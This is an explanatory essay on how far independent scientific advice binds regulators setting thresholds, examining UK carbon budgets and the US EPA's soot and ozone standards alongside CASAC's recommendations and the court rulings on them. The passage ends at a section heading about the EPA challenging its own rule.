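# How far independent scientific advice binds regulators who set numerical thresholds

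## Thresholds, advisory panels and degrees of binding force

Governments control many risks by setting regulatory thresholds, which are numbers in a rule or law at which a duty, limit or ban begins to apply. An air-quality standard caps the soot in a cubic metre of air, a catch limit caps the tonnes of a fish stock that boats may land in a year, and a cut-off in the EU's AI law puts extra duties on companies that train models with more than a certain amount of computing power. Before setting a threshold, a regulator often has to consult an advisory panel, a group of experts outside its chain of command who make recommendations but do not issue the rule.

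An advisory panel's recommended number seldom binds the regulator unless a statute makes it binding. Quite often the regulator may choose another number but must explain why. A split panel, whose members recommend different numbers or different answers (usually as a majority and a minority), leaves the regulator more room, because some expert on the panel has probably already argued for what the regulator wants to do.

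### How much harm occurs, and how much to accept

Some regulatory thresholds seem to follow directly from the science. If a chemical does nothing below a certain dose and poisons people above it, a regulator can set the legal limit a little below that dose. Toxicologists also call this dose a threshold, but it is a property of the chemical, whereas people choose the regulatory threshold. Many hazards have no safe dose on which to base a limit.

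The standard legal reference on hazards with no safe threshold is the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations, Inc.* (2001). Private parties and several states had challenged the limits on ozone and particles that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) revised in 1997. The Clean Air Act requires the agency to set such limits at a level "requisite to protect the public health" with "an adequate margin of safety". The challengers argued that ozone and particles are "nonthreshold" pollutants, which do some harm at any concentration above zero, so the agency had to make judgements of degree. A lower court agreed with them that the agency had no clear criterion for where to set the limits. The Supreme Court did not dispute that the pollutants were nonthreshold, but it reversed the lower court on this point. It held that Congress may leave judgements of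 degree to an agency if it gives enough guidance, and that the word "requisite", which it read as neither lower nor higher than necessary, gave enough.

Justice Scalia, writing for the Court, also described the agency's task as a sequence. The EPA identifies the maximum concentration that the public health can tolerate, lowers it to leave a margin of safety, and sets the standard there. For a pollutant with no safe level, the first step requires a choice about how much harm is tolerable. Epidemiologists can estimate how many more people die early when the air holds 12 micrograms per cubic metre (µg/m³) of PM2.5, fine particles up to 2.5 micrometres across, than when it holds 9, but those estimates do not determine how many early deaths the public "can tolerate". The Act does not settle the choice by requiring a standard of zero, since, as Justice Breyer pointed out in a separate opinion,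 it does not oblige the EPA to eliminate every risk, however slight.

Setting a threshold requires a factual judgment about what harm occurs at each level and a choice of risk tolerance, the amount of risk the decision-maker is willing to accept. A scientific panel's claim to deference is strongest on the facts. Two members who agree on every estimate of deaths may still recommend different limits, such as 8 and 11 µg/m³, because one wants a wider safety margin. Two others may want the same margin but recommend different limits because they disagree about whether the studies at low concentrations are reliable. In both cases the regulator receives two numbers and can't tell why they differ unless the members give their reasons. Many disagreements are of both kinds, since how much weight to give a shaky study depends partly on technical judgment and partly on which mistake one would rather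 make.

Legislators also differ in how much of the choice they hand to the panel. In *Whitman* the Court held that the EPA may not consider the cost of compliance when it sets an air standard, so the standard is supposed to rest on a judgement about health alone. The UK's climate advisers must consider affordability, competitiveness, energy security and fuel poverty as well as climate science when they recommend limits on emissions. A minister who sets a different limit may accept all of their science but weigh the factors differently.

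### Four degrees of binding force

The binding force of a recommendation is how far it legally limits what the regulator may decide. Most recommendations fall into one of four degrees.

Under the weakest requirement, the regulator must consult the panel but may then decide as it sees fit. The UK government, for example, must consult its climate advisers on any new carbon trading scheme.

A regulator with a duty to explain may depart from the panel's advice only if it publishes its reasons. The EPA may set an air standard that the seven-member Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee (CASAC) did not recommend, but it must explain any important difference.

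Under a ceiling rule, the decision-maker may choose any number up to the panel's but may not exceed it. For example, the regional councils that manage US fisheries may not set a catch limit higher than the level their scientific advisers recommend.

Under a trigger rule, a panel's recommendation automatically creates a duty for others. For example, when the US Preventive Services Task Force, a panel of medical experts, gives a screening test or a medicine one of its top two grades, most private health insurers must cover it at no charge to the patient.

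The order reflects binding strength only roughly. A ceiling strictly limits how high a regulator can set a threshold, but not how low, and a trigger rule may put heavier burdens on third parties than on the regulator.

Britain's carbon budgets are a clear example of the duty to explain. A carbon budget caps the greenhouse gases that the UK may emit over five years, and ministers must set it at least 12 years ahead. An independent statutory body, the Committee on Climate Change (now the Climate Change Committee), advises them. Under section 9 of the *Climate Change Act 2008*, the minister must take the Committee's advice into account before presenting a draft budget to Parliament. If the draft level differs from the Committee's recommendation, the minister must also publish the reasons. The reasons therefore come out alongside the draft that Parliament has to approve. The minister may choose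 how to publish them, and the section sets no standard for how good they must be.

Ministers have rarely needed much of this freedom. In June 2026 the government proposed a seventh budget of 535 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent for 2038 to 2042, and told Parliament that it agreed with the Committee's advice on the level (statement reproduced in Parallel Parliament, 2026). Parliament passed the budget later that month, according to the Committee's *Response to Parliament passing the Seventh Carbon Budget into law*.

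The fifth budget, in 2016, is more instructive because it is hard to say whether the government departed from the advice. The Committee had recommended 1,765 million tonnes for 2028 to 2032, including emissions from international shipping, and had said that 1,725 million would be appropriate if shipping was excluded. The government excluded shipping and legislated 1,725 million. In *CCC welcomes Government backing for fifth carbon budget and continued ambition* (2016), the Committee announced that ministers had accepted its advice, but repeated that the conditions for including shipping had been met. The government gave its detailed response in the impact assessment published with the order, according to the Department of Energy and Climate Change's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Carbon Budget Order 2016* (2016).

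Ministers departed more plainly from the Committee's advice that year on a less prominent number. The Committee had recommended that the government use no carbon credits from outside the EU's emissions trading system to meet the third budget, but ministers allowed up to 55 million tonnes of them. The duty to give reasons in section 9 applies to the level of the budget, not to a limit on credits.

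### What a US court checks

In the United States much of the pressure behind a duty to explain comes from the courts. Opponents of a rule can ask judges to set it aside as "arbitrary" or "capricious", which sounds like an accusation of whim. The test is more particular than that. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court that heard the latest challenge to the soot standard, restated it in *Commonwealth of Kentucky v. EPA* (2026). A rule fails, among other reasons, if the agency:

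- relied on a consideration that the law does not allow;
- entirely failed to consider an important aspect of the problem;
- gave an explanation that runs counter to the evidence before it; or
- adopted something so implausible that neither a difference in view nor expertise could account for it.

The judges read the record to decide whether the agency considered the relevant factors and reasonably explained how it got from the evidence to its conclusion, not whether they would have picked the same number. They give the agency "an extreme degree of deference" when it is evaluating scientific data within its expertise. They are much less deferential about its legal powers, and decide for themselves whether a statute allowed the EPA to act at all.

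In the 2026 case the court upheld an annual soot standard of 9 µg/m³ but added that 9 was not the only permissible judgement on that record. An Administrator may also reverse a predecessor's decision, but must explain why. Two Administrators could therefore look at much the same evidence, choose different numbers and both win in court.

The panel's advice enters this review as part of the record. If a panel unanimously recommends a number and the agency picks another, challengers can cite the panel's report to argue that the agency's explanation runs counter to the evidence. If the panel splits, the agency can point to experts who share its reading, and a judge will find it hard to call the choice too implausible to be a difference in view. That is probably the main legal reason why a split widens the regulator's options. In the soot case, the levels that CASAC's members would accept ranged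 from 8 to 11 µg/m³, and the judges remarked that the agency's choice of 9 was near the middle of the majority's range.

### Legal force and practical force

Regulators can find a recommendation hard to ignore even when it has little legal force. Their staff must justify departing from it, a lawsuit may delay the rule, and ministers who overrule well-known scientists may damage their own reputations. These pressures vary a good deal with the panel's standing.

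Averchenkova, Fankhauser and Finnegan (2018), in *The role of independent bodies in climate governance*, studied how far the advice of the UK's climate committee binds the government. The committee had no formal powers to change government policy and relied on political embarrassment and the threat of judicial review. Governments had nonetheless generally followed its advice on carbon targets, "albeit not always to the letter". Its wider policy recommendations, such as those on emissions from buildings and on carbon capture, had less influence. The government was only obliged to respond to them, and its responses were often non-committal.

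The comparison is too weak to show that the duty to explain caused the difference. A carbon budget takes effect more than a decade later, quite possibly under another government, while a new rule for buildings costs somebody money now. Ministers might well accept the budget more readily whatever the law required of them. Fankhauser had also been a member of the Committee, as the report discloses. The study does support a narrower point, that advice embarrasses a government only when people use it. Opposition politicians cited the Committee particularly often in Parliament, usually to press for more ambitious policy.

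Following the panel does not protect a regulator from lawsuits either. The EPA's limit of 9 µg/m³ fell inside the range that the majority of CASAC recommended, but industry groups and states still sued, and more than two years passed between the rule and the judgment that upheld it. Some of the cost and delay that people attribute to defying experts therefore comes from setting a contentious number.

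### Votes, consensus and splits

Panels mainly reach their recommendations by majority vote or by consensus. Those that seek consensus try to redraft the text until every member can accept it. They may recommend a range instead of a single number, or report that they could not agree. CASAC did not reach consensus in the review that led to the EPA's 2020 decision on soot. Some members supported keeping the standard at 12 µg/m³ and others supported lowering it, and the Administrator kept it.

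A panel's vote gives a clear answer, but outsiders cannot tell how close it was or why members dissented unless the panel publishes the tally and the dissenters' reasons. A consensus text can hide serious disagreement behind a wide range or cautious wording.

The effect of a split also depends on how binding the advice is. A split changes little in law if the regulator need only consult. If the regulator must explain any departure from the advice, a split makes it unclear what would count as a departure. Section 9 of the British Act refers to the level "recommended by the Committee", as though there would always be exactly one. The alternative figures of 2016 already fitted that wording poorly, even though the members were not split.

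Ceiling and trigger rules need a single answer from the panel, so the panel's own decision rule in effect becomes part of the law. If a bare majority is enough, one member's vote can decide how much fish a fleet may land or which tests an insurer must pay for.

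## US air-quality standards: the duty to explain a departure

The US Clean Air Act, like Britain's Climate Change Act, says little about how good a regulator's reasons must be when it departs from its advisers' recommendations. But companies, states and health groups often challenge air standards in court, so judges have had to decide what counts as an adequate explanation. In 2006 the EPA kept an annual soot limit weaker than CASAC recommended, and in 2008 it set an ozone limit that was also weaker than recommended. It lost in court over soot but won over ozone, even though only the ozone panel had been unanimous.

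### What the Clean Air Act requires

The EPA sets two standards for each of six common pollutants. The primary standard protects health, and the secondary standard protects "public welfare", which includes crops, forests, buildings and visibility. Under the test at issue in *Whitman*, a primary standard must be "requisite" to protect health, with an adequate margin of safety, "in the judgment of the Administrator", the head of the EPA. The reference to the Administrator's judgment matters in the cases below because it gives the final choice to the Administrator, not the panel.

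For each standard, the EPA chooses an indicator (which gas or size of particle to measure), a level (the permitted concentration), an averaging time (such as eight hours or a year) and a form (the rule for deciding whether a place complies, for instance by ignoring its few worst days). CASAC may advise on all four, and the EPA may depart from its advice on any of them.

Congress created CASAC in 1977. According to the D.C. Circuit in *State of Mississippi v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2013), legislators wanted "continued independent scientific review" of the agency's judgement, and wanted the committee's views in the official record so that judges could consider them too. The Administrator appoints its seven members, and outside specialists join them for each pollutant. The particle panel had 22 people in 2006 and the ozone panel had 23.

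The Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee (CASAC) must review the standards every five years and recommend any changes it thinks appropriate. If a proposed standard "differs in any important respect from any of" CASAC's recommendations, 42 U.S.C. 7607(d)(3) requires the EPA to publish "an explanation of the reasons for such differences". Paragraph (d)(6) extends the same duty to the final rule.

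### From the studies to the courtroom

A review goes through six steps:

1. EPA staff write a science assessment, which reviews the published research on what the pollutant does at different concentrations. CASAC and the public comment on drafts.
2. Staff estimate how much harm various limits would prevent, and write a policy assessment with a range of limits that the evidence could support. The Act does not require this document, but judges use it to check how the agency got from the science to its number.
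3. CASAC reviews the policy assessment and writes to the Administrator, usually recommending a range.
4. After consulting other parts of the government, the Administrator publishes a proposed rule, which must summarise CASAC's advice and explain any important difference from it.
5. The public comments, and the Administrator publishes a final rule, again with reasons. The EPA received about 430,000 written comments on its 2015 ozone proposal.
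6. Opponents on either side may ask the D.C. Circuit to set the rule aside.

The 2006 soot review began in October 1997. Environmental groups sued in 2003 because the EPA had missed its five-year deadline, and the settlement set the timetable for the later steps, which went fairly quickly. Staff finished the science assessment in October 2004 and the policy paper in June 2005, and CASAC sent letters that June and September, according to *PM NAAQS Update* (2005), a briefing from the US Agriculture Department's Natural Resources Conservation Service. The Administrator then had until December to sign a proposal and until September 2006 to sign a final rule. Courts also oversaw the timetables of the 2008 and 2015 ozone reviews.

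These are the health-based limits that came out of the three reviews:

| Rule | Previous limit | CASAC's range | EPA's choice | Court's ruling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soot, annual, 2006 | 15 µg/m³ | 13 to 14 | 15 | Back to the EPA, 2009 |
| Ozone, eight-hour, 2008 | 0.08 parts per million (ppm) | 0.060 to 0.070 | 0.075 | Upheld, 2013 |
| Ozone, eight-hour, 2015 | 0.075 ppm | 0.060 to 0.070 | 0.070 | Upheld, 2019 |

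### Soot in 2006

In January 2006 the EPA proposed cutting the daily limit on PM2.5 from 65 to 35 µg/m³ but keeping the annual limit at 15, where it had stood since 1997. The particle panel had voted 20 to 2 for a lower annual limit, and CASAC had recommended 13 to 14. Some accounts give the bottom of the range as 12, possibly because the D.C. Circuit, in *American Farm Bureau Federation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2009), at one point gave 12 to 14 as the combined request of CASAC and various health groups. Later in the opinion the court gave CASAC's own range as 13 to 14, as did the Congressional Research Service (2007).

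Lippmann (2006), a former CASAC chair who had also served on the particle panel, explained the choice of 13 in a talk to state and local air officials. The EPA's risk assessment, which modeled how many illnesses and deaths each limit would prevent, had shown benefits from a limit below 15, but its uncertainties grew rapidly below 13, so the panel went no lower. The panel also had direct evidence from studies in Canada, Phoenix and Santa Clara County, California, which had linked short-term rises in soot to ill health in places where the annual average was already about 13.

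According to Lippmann, the EPA had never before proposed a level outside CASAC's range. In March 2006 the committee wrote to ask the Administrator to reconsider. In September, after the final rule had kept the level at 15, it wrote again to say unanimously that the decision did not provide an adequate margin of safety. The Congressional Research Service, in *Air Quality Standards and Sound Science*, described these interventions as unprecedented. The court declined to consider the September letter because it was written after the Administrator signed the rule and so was not part of the record.

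The EPA defended the annual limit of 15 µg/m³ with two large studies of long-term exposure, in which average concentrations were about 18 µg/m³. It set the limit somewhat below that average and left the effects of short-term exposure to the daily limit. It did not dispute what CASAC had written about the short-term studies, but thought it "more appropriate" to use them for the daily limit.

The court held this explanation inadequate, because the EPA had used short-term studies to set the annual limit in 1997 and gave no good reason for ignoring them now. CASAC had also pointed out a gap in the daily limit. Some cities have fairly high soot all year but rarely exceed 35 on any day, so a daily limit of 35 requires little reduction there. The EPA had predicted that measures to cut the worst days would also lower soot on ordinary days, as had happened in Philadelphia and Los Angeles. The judges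 noted that the declines in those cities had probably come from controls on other pollutants, and that places already meeting the daily limit would not have to act.

The judges also faulted the EPA for dismissing two studies that linked soot to weaker lungs in children. CASAC had not mentioned the more important one, a study of children in Southern California, but EPA staff had, and they thought it supported a limit of 13 if the Administrator gave it much weight. Legal Planet's *The importance of outside advisors and career staff* (2009), a post on an environmental-law blog, described the ruling as a whole as giving weight to the views of career staff alongside those of outside advisers.

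The EPA did win on the risk assessment, even though it was a main ground for CASAC's recommendation. On the challengers' reading, the assessment predicted 3,700 premature deaths in nine cities under the EPA's limits, and perhaps 80% fewer with an annual limit of 12. CASAC and the staff both thought it was good enough to use. The EPA argued that the underlying studies could not show whether soot is harmless below some concentration, so the model would always predict a smaller risk from a lower limit. The court accepted this because the agency had considered the problem and listed its concerns. CASAC's confidence in the model therefore did not bind the EPA. Its list of studies came closer to binding the agency, which had accepted their findings and then set them aside without a proper reason.

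### Ozone in 2008

Ground-level ozone irritates the lungs and sends some people with asthma to hospital. The 1997 limit was 0.08 ppm over eight hours, or 0.084 in practice because of rounding. In October 2006 all 23 members of the ozone panel recommended a level between 0.060 and 0.070. In March 2007 CASAC wrote that "overwhelming scientific evidence" supported a limit no higher than 0.070. The EPA chose 0.075 and acknowledged that this was above the recommended range.

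Mississippi and industry groups sued, arguing that 0.075 was too strict. The D.C. Circuit rejected their case, relying partly on CASAC's unanimous letter. Other states, New York City, and health and environmental groups also sued, arguing that 0.075 was too weak and that the EPA had not properly explained its departure from CASAC's advice.

The dispute was over ozone's health effects between 0.060 and 0.080 ppm, where there was little direct evidence. In the best experiments, William Adams exposed thirty volunteers to measured amounts of ozone, testing 0.08 and 0.06 ppm but nothing in between. The effects were clear at 0.08. At 0.06, at most six volunteers lost a tenth or more of their lung function, and Adams did not think the average effect was statistically significant. CASAC's experts disagreed about how much weight to give the 0.06 result, and one called the number of data points "pitiful".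 The EPA also had more than 250 studies of whole populations, some of which found harm well below 0.075 ppm, but it doubted that ozone alone was responsible at such low concentrations.

The court said that the EPA must give a sound scientific reason for a departure if it disputes CASAC's scientific analysis. If it accepts the science, it may instead explain the policy considerations that led it to a different number, and judges will then check only that the choice was not arbitrary.

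The EPA's explanation was weak under this test because it described declining certainty below 0.075 in general terms but made no specific finding about 0.070, the top of CASAC's range. The judges said this would have been "unacceptable" if CASAC had concluded, as a matter of science, that harm was likely at 0.070. They could not tell whether it had, because CASAC had never explained whether it expected people to fall ill at 0.070 or simply thought that level a prudent margin. CASAC had also conceded that scientists were uncertain about which lower level would be fully protective. The court therefore assumed that CASAC, like the EPA, had made a judgement about safety, and under the Act the Administrator's judgement prevails where the two differ on that.

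The EPA lost in 2009 and won in 2013, and the two cases differed in the precision of CASAC's advice and the quality of the EPA's reply. In the 2009 case, on soot, CASAC pointed to named studies in places with cleaner air than the limit allowed, and the EPA agreed about the findings. In the 2013 case, on ozone, CASAC gave a range with no stated finding at its upper end, and the EPA worked through each kind of evidence and explained its doubts. The size of the majority clearly does not explain the outcomes, since the EPA lost against a panel split 20 to 2 and won against a unanimous one. A change of judges also seems an unlikely explanation, since Judge Griffith heard both cases (and the 2019 one). The 2009 judges did not sort CASAC's advice into science and policy as the 2013 judges did, but their ruling fits the distinction reasonably well, since they accepted the EPA's reasoned doubts about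 the risk assessment.

### Ozone in 2015

In the next ozone review, CASAC separated its scientific findings from its policy advice, a distinction the court had found missing. The ruling may or may not have prompted the change. CASAC wrote that the scientific evidence supported a range from 0.060 to 0.070 ppm, and that choosing a level within the range was a policy judgement. In what it called policy advice, it recommended a level below 0.070 ppm, because at 0.070 ppm there was already "substantial scientific certainty of a variety of adverse effects".

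Health and environmental groups argued in court that the EPA's choice of 0.070 was an unexplained departure from CASAC's advice, but the D.C. Circuit disagreed in *Murray Energy Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2019). It held that the EPA must fully explain a departure from CASAC's scientific recommendations, but that judges defer to the agency on policy, and 0.070 was within the scientific range. The EPA had also justified the limit by estimating that it would protect 96% to more than 99% of children in the cities it studied from repeated exposure to 0.060 or more while they were active and breathing hard. The challengers answered that some 18,000 children would still have repeated exposures of 0.070 or more in the worst year and place. The judges replied that the Act does not require zero risk.

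The 2019 ruling is hard to reconcile fully with the court's 2013 decision. In 2013, CASAC's advice had lacked a statement that harm was likely at 0.070. CASAC had since written something very close to that, but it made no difference because the committee had also included 0.070 in the range that science supported. To hold the EPA below 0.070, it would have had to set the top of that range lower. A panel that is candid about the limits of its science therefore gives up some of its leverage, and a panel that cares mostly about the outcome has a reason to present its caution as science.

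Lippmann thought that CASAC should avoid policy advice as far as possible, but conceded that many of the terms it has to use sit on the border between science and policy. For example, nobody had settled what counts as an "adverse" effect. Lippmann thought the Administrator or Congress should answer questions such as whether it is acceptable for a child exposed to lead to lose one or two IQ points, or for a chronically ill old person to die three days early.

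In 2008 the EPA wrote that a 10% loss of lung function should count as adverse for sensitive people. New experiments then found losses of that size at ozone levels of around 0.060 ppm. In its 2015 review, the EPA switched to guidelines from the American Thoracic Society, a body of lung specialists, under which a temporary loss counts as adverse if respiratory symptoms accompany it. The experiments had not found a significant rise in symptoms at those levels. The court accepted the change because the EPA had explained it.

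### Standards for plants and visibility

The EPA did much worse on its secondary standards. The court sent all three back for the agency to explain or reconsider, in 2009, 2013 and 2019. It did so in the first two cases mainly because the EPA had tried to reuse its health limit without saying what level of protection it was aiming for.

For soot the welfare concern was haze. CASAC and the EPA's staff recommended a separate limit of 20 to 30 µg/m³ over four to eight hours in the middle of the day, when humidity interferes least with visibility. They relied on studies in which people rated photographs and simulated views, and most accepted a view of 40 to 60 kilometres. The EPA thought this evidence too subjective. It set no visibility target of its own and adopted the health limits, because 27% of counties would fail them and only 24% would fail one version of CASAC's standard. Under six other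 versions within CASAC's range, 47% to 85% of counties would have failed. CASAC had warned the EPA that the similarity was "a numerical coincidence". In 2009 the D.C. Circuit held that the EPA had to set a target, because the Act requires a secondary standard to "specify a level of air quality" requisite to protect public welfare.

In 2008 the EPA did much the same with ozone's effects on plants. All but one member of the CASAC panel wanted a separate standard that added up a plant's exposure over a growing season, and the committee recommended a level between 7 and 15 ppm-hours, the unit for that cumulative exposure. The EPA compared its health limit with a seasonal level of 21 ppm-hours, found that the two overlapped, and kept the health limit. The 2013 court sent the standard back because the EPA never said that 21 was the right level.

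The 2015 standard for plants is the best test of the idea that precise advice binds more tightly, because CASAC was clear on some points and unclear on others. It told the EPA that a study of cottonwood seedlings received "too much emphasis" but used the same study in its own figures. The EPA dropped the study, which raised the exposure associated with a 6% loss of tree growth from 17 to 19 ppm-hours. The D.C. Circuit allowed this because of CASAC's "mixed messages". CASAC also cited a study of aspens to support a 2% target for growth loss, but it mistook an annual loss of more than 20% for a cumulative one. The EPA showed the error, and the court sided with the agency on that point too.

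The EPA lost on the points where CASAC's advice had been specific. CASAC had called a 6% loss in a single year "unacceptably high", and had advised that if the EPA averaged exposure over three years it should lower the level, since an average can hide one very damaging season. The EPA averaged over three years without lowering the level, and had no data to show that bad seasons would stay below 19 ppm-hours. CASAC had also written that a level of 10 ppm-hours was needed to reduce visible damage to leaves. The EPA set no level for leaf damage, citing uncertainty, but the judges held that uncertainty alone did not justify this. In 2014 the same court had let the EPA decline to set a standard for the pollutants that cause acid rain, but then the agency had explained the uncertainties in great detail and CASAC had agreed with it.

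### What a failed explanation costs

The EPA can still choose the threshold after losing in court, because a remand, an order sending a rule back to the agency, does not set a new number. After the 2019 ruling on plants, the EPA could lower the level, adopt CASAC's seasonal measure, or keep its three-year average and explain it better.

The judges also left the defective standards in force. In February 2009 they reasoned that the EPA could cure its failure to explain, and that striking down a limit because it might be too weak would remove the protection it did give. This is sensible for public health in the short run, but it leaves a weak limit in place even when the regulator departed from advice in order to keep it. The annual soot limit of 15 µg/m³, set in 1997, was still in force after the ruling, more than two years after the EPA had rejected the recommended 13 to 14 µg/m³. According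 to the Congressional Research Service, some 88 million people lived in counties that the EPA had classed as failing to meet even the 1997 standards for fine particles.

Delays can be long even when the EPA wins in court. After setting the 2008 ozone standard, the agency asked the court to pause the lawsuits while it reconsidered the standard. In September 2011 it dropped the reconsideration and left the question to the next regular review, and the court did not rule until July 2013. The EPA also missed the deadline for that review, and a federal judge ordered it to finish by 1 October 2015, according to *Motion to Intervene on 2015 Ozone Standard*, a filing by the environmental law group Earthjustice. The EPA then chose 0.070 ppm, the top of the range that CASAC had recommended nine years earlier. The delay was even longer for the standard protecting plants. CASAC's ozone panel had backed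 a seasonal limit by 2007, but the EPA still had not adopted one when the court sent the plant standard back for the second time, in August 2019.

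## The US soot standard from 2019 to 2026: a split panel

In the soot and ozone reviews of 2006 to 2015, CASAC was unanimous or close to it, and judges mainly had to decide how well the EPA had explained departing from its advice. The committee then split over the annual PM2.5 limit in 2019 and again in 2022. The EPA kept the limit at 12 µg/m³ after the 2019 advice and cut it to 9 after the 2022 advice.

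The EPA set the limit of 12 µg/m³ in the review that followed its 2009 court defeat over soot. By then, population studies had found significant links between PM2.5 and ill health at concentrations between 12.8 and 14.8 µg/m³, according to the Kentucky Attorney General's *Petition for Writ of Certiorari*, which 25 states filed with the Supreme Court in 2026. The EPA chose a limit just below that range, and the D.C. Circuit upheld it in 2014.

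### Keeping 12 in 2020

In its 2019 letter to the Administrator, CASAC agreed that long-standing research linked PM2.5 to deaths and serious illness. Members disagreed about whether PM2.5 caused the harm that researchers had found below the annual limit of 12 micrograms per cubic meter, and so about whether that limit was adequate. The EPA's 2020 final rule, *Review of the National Ambient Air Quality Standards for Particulate Matter*, describes both positions.

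The members who wanted to keep 12 thought that confounding could explain the links. People in sootier places may also be poorer, smoke more or breathe more of other pollutants, and researchers who adjust for this imperfectly will attribute some of the extra deaths to soot. These members cited reviews of "accountability" studies, which check whether health improved after soot levels fell, and wrote that the reductions had "not clearly reduced mortality risks". They also saw no use in the EPA's risk assessment because they thought its modelers had no justification for assuming that the link between soot and deaths was causal.

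The members who wanted a lower limit pointed out that studies had found the links in different places, periods and populations, and with different statistical methods. Some studies still found them after leaving out everyone whose estimated exposure was above 12. Experiments on volunteers and animals had also shown plausible ways for soot to damage the body. These members thought it "highly unlikely" that confounding could explain so much evidence. The panel disagreed mostly about facts, not simply about how many deaths to tolerate.

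The Administrator, Andrew Wheeler, largely adopted the doubters' reasoning. He had most confidence in harms that both experiments and population studies supported, but the experiments had used concentrations far above those in ordinary air. The most consistent effect, on blood vessels, appeared at about 149 µg/m³ and above, whereas two-hour readings in places that meet the limits almost never exceed 32 µg/m³. The accountability studies that found better health covered places where the air initially averaged about 13 µg/m³ or more, so none of them showed what lowering the limit from 12 µg/m³ would achieve. He concluded that a stricter limit would be more than "requisite" to protect health.

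Both of Wheeler's points are weaker than they look because they rest on missing evidence. An experiment that lasts a few hours can't reproduce years of breathing soot, and researchers could have found a benefit from cleaning air that already met the limit only by studying places with such air. The EPA acknowledged in the same rule that Congress required a margin of safety partly to account for inconclusive evidence, but Wheeler could choose the size of that margin.

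The agency's staff, by contrast, concluded in their 2020 policy assessment that the evidence called the annual limit into question and supported considering a lower one. The EPA noted this in its *Reconsideration of the National Ambient Air Quality Standards for Particulate Matter* (2024), the rule that replaced Wheeler's, and disclosed that a majority of CASAC members had favoured keeping the limit at 12 in 2019. Wheeler's rule had referred only to "some" members and "other" members.

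Wheeler could quote CASAC members to give the sound scientific reason that the 2013 ozone ruling requires, but no court has decided whether his reasons were good enough. Several groups sued, but in 2021 the EPA asked the D.C. Circuit to pause the case while the agency reviewed the decision, and the court extended the pause eight times. By June 2026 the case had been on hold for more than five years.

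### The average study against the lowest study

Most of the evidence about long-term exposure comes from studies that compare the health of large numbers of people who breathe different amounts of soot. These studies can't identify a concentration at which harm begins, and they are most informative near their average concentration, where most of their data lie. If researchers find extra deaths in a population whose air averaged 10 µg/m³, the EPA can be fairly confident about harm around 10 and much less confident about harm at 6. The agency therefore uses each study's average concentration as a reference point, and has to decide which studies to count and how to combine their averages.

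Wheeler counted US studies that measured exposure with ground monitors, because monitors also determine whether a place complies with the limit. In 19 of 21 such studies the average exposure was 12 µg/m³ or higher, and the mean of the averages was 13.5, above the limit of 12. He offered this as a fallback argument for readers who trusted population studies more than he did, and he warned against relying heavily on any one study.

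His successor, Michael Regan, looked for the lowest average in any key US study, which was 9.3 µg/m³, and set the limit somewhat below it. He also gave weight to "hybrid" studies, which he called an advance in the science. These combine monitor readings with modeled estimates, so they can include people who live far from a monitor. By the 25 states' count, only two of the new studies in his review relied on ground monitors, and only one of those had an average below 12 µg/m³. Much of the new evidence about cleaner air therefore probably came from hybrid studies, and if the EPA had set them aside, it would have seen less reason to lower the limit.

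The method of combining the studies matters at least as much. Adding a study with an average of 9.3 to Wheeler's 21 would lower the mean of the averages only from 13.5 to 13.3. Five such studies would lower it to 12.7, still above the limit of 12. Because older studies of dirtier air dominate the mean, Wheeler's method would respond very slowly to findings of harm in cleaner air. Regan's method responds at once, but a single study can determine the limit, and that study may have flaws that the others do not share.

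Regan's approach was closer to the EPA's past practice. The limit of 12 had been just below the lowest average the agency relied on at the time, and the D.C. Circuit noted in 2026 that it had upheld limits set this way several times. The approach tends to push limits down over time. The national average concentration of PM2.5 fell by 43% in the first two decades of the century, to 7.6 µg/m³, so newer studies will generally cover cleaner air. If researchers keep finding harm at those lower concentrations, the lowest average will keep falling.

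The two Administrators also drew different conclusions from the placement of monitors. An area complies only if its highest monitor is within the limit, and that monitor often reads 10% to 20% above the local average. A city whose highest monitor reads 12 µg/m³ would therefore average 10 or 11. Wheeler treated this gap as extra protection that a limit of 12 already provided. Regan was concerned about people who live near the highest monitor and breathe more soot than average.

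### Cutting the limit to 9

The EPA announced in June 2021 that it would reconsider Wheeler's decision, and in May 2022 it published a supplement to the 2019 science assessment that covered newer studies. CASAC, most of whose members were new, reviewed the drafts. All of its members now thought 12 µg/m³ was too high. A majority recommended a limit of 8 to 10, and a minority 10 to 11. The EPA said the two groups had weighed the studies differently. Regan chose 9, the middle of the majority's range, and said this put most weight on the strongest evidence while allowing for its uncertainties.

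| | 2020 rule | 2024 rule |
|---|---|---|
| CASAC on the annual limit | Majority: keep 12. Minority: lower it | Majority: 8 to 10. Minority: 10 to 11 |
| EPA's annual limit | 12 µg/m³ | 9 µg/m³ |
| Benchmark | 13.5, the mean of the averages in monitor-based studies | 9.3, the lowest average in a key US study |
| CASAC on the daily limit | All: keep 35 | Majority: 25 to 30. Minority: keep 35 |
| EPA's daily limit | 35 µg/m³ | 35 µg/m³ |

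How far new evidence drove the change is still in dispute. The 25 states argue that little had changed since 2020 and that Regan chose to put less weight on the same uncertainties. The EPA replied that the newer studies adjusted better for confounding and had found harm at lower concentrations. Of the two CASAC members who served in both reviews, one had supported 12 in 2019 but later found it inadequate in light of the latest evidence, which supports the EPA somewhat. But the data alone did not determine either Administrator's number, and since the EPA's staff already doubted the limit in 2020, Regan could probably have made a respectable case for lowering it without the new studies.

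### The daily limit

In 2019 all of CASAC agreed that the daily limit of 35 µg/m³ should stay. In 2022 a majority called it inadequate and recommended 25 to 30, while a minority wanted to keep it. Regan sided with the minority and kept it, although he used the majority's range for the annual limit.

The EPA kept the daily limit at 35 because it found too little evidence to question that limit, and because it expected an annual limit of 9 to reduce soot on the worst days as well as on average ones. Its risk assessment suggested that the annual limit was the stricter of the two in most of the country, so lowering it would do the most good. The agency also noted that CASAC had not reached consensus in 2022 but had agreed on 35 in the earlier review.

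The last of these reasons is the weakest. On the annual limit, Regan relied on the 2022 committee's unanimity and set aside the view of the 2019 majority. On the daily limit, he cited the 2019 committee to support a number that most of the 2022 committee had rejected. Choosing between an old panel and a new one gives a regulator even more room than choosing between two camps on the same panel. The reason about peaks is better. The 2009 court had doubted that a daily limit would do much for cities with steady soot. An annual limit of 9 does bind such cities, but it does not guarantee that a city with clean air most of the year will avoid a few very sooty days.

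### The EPA asks a court to strike down its own rule

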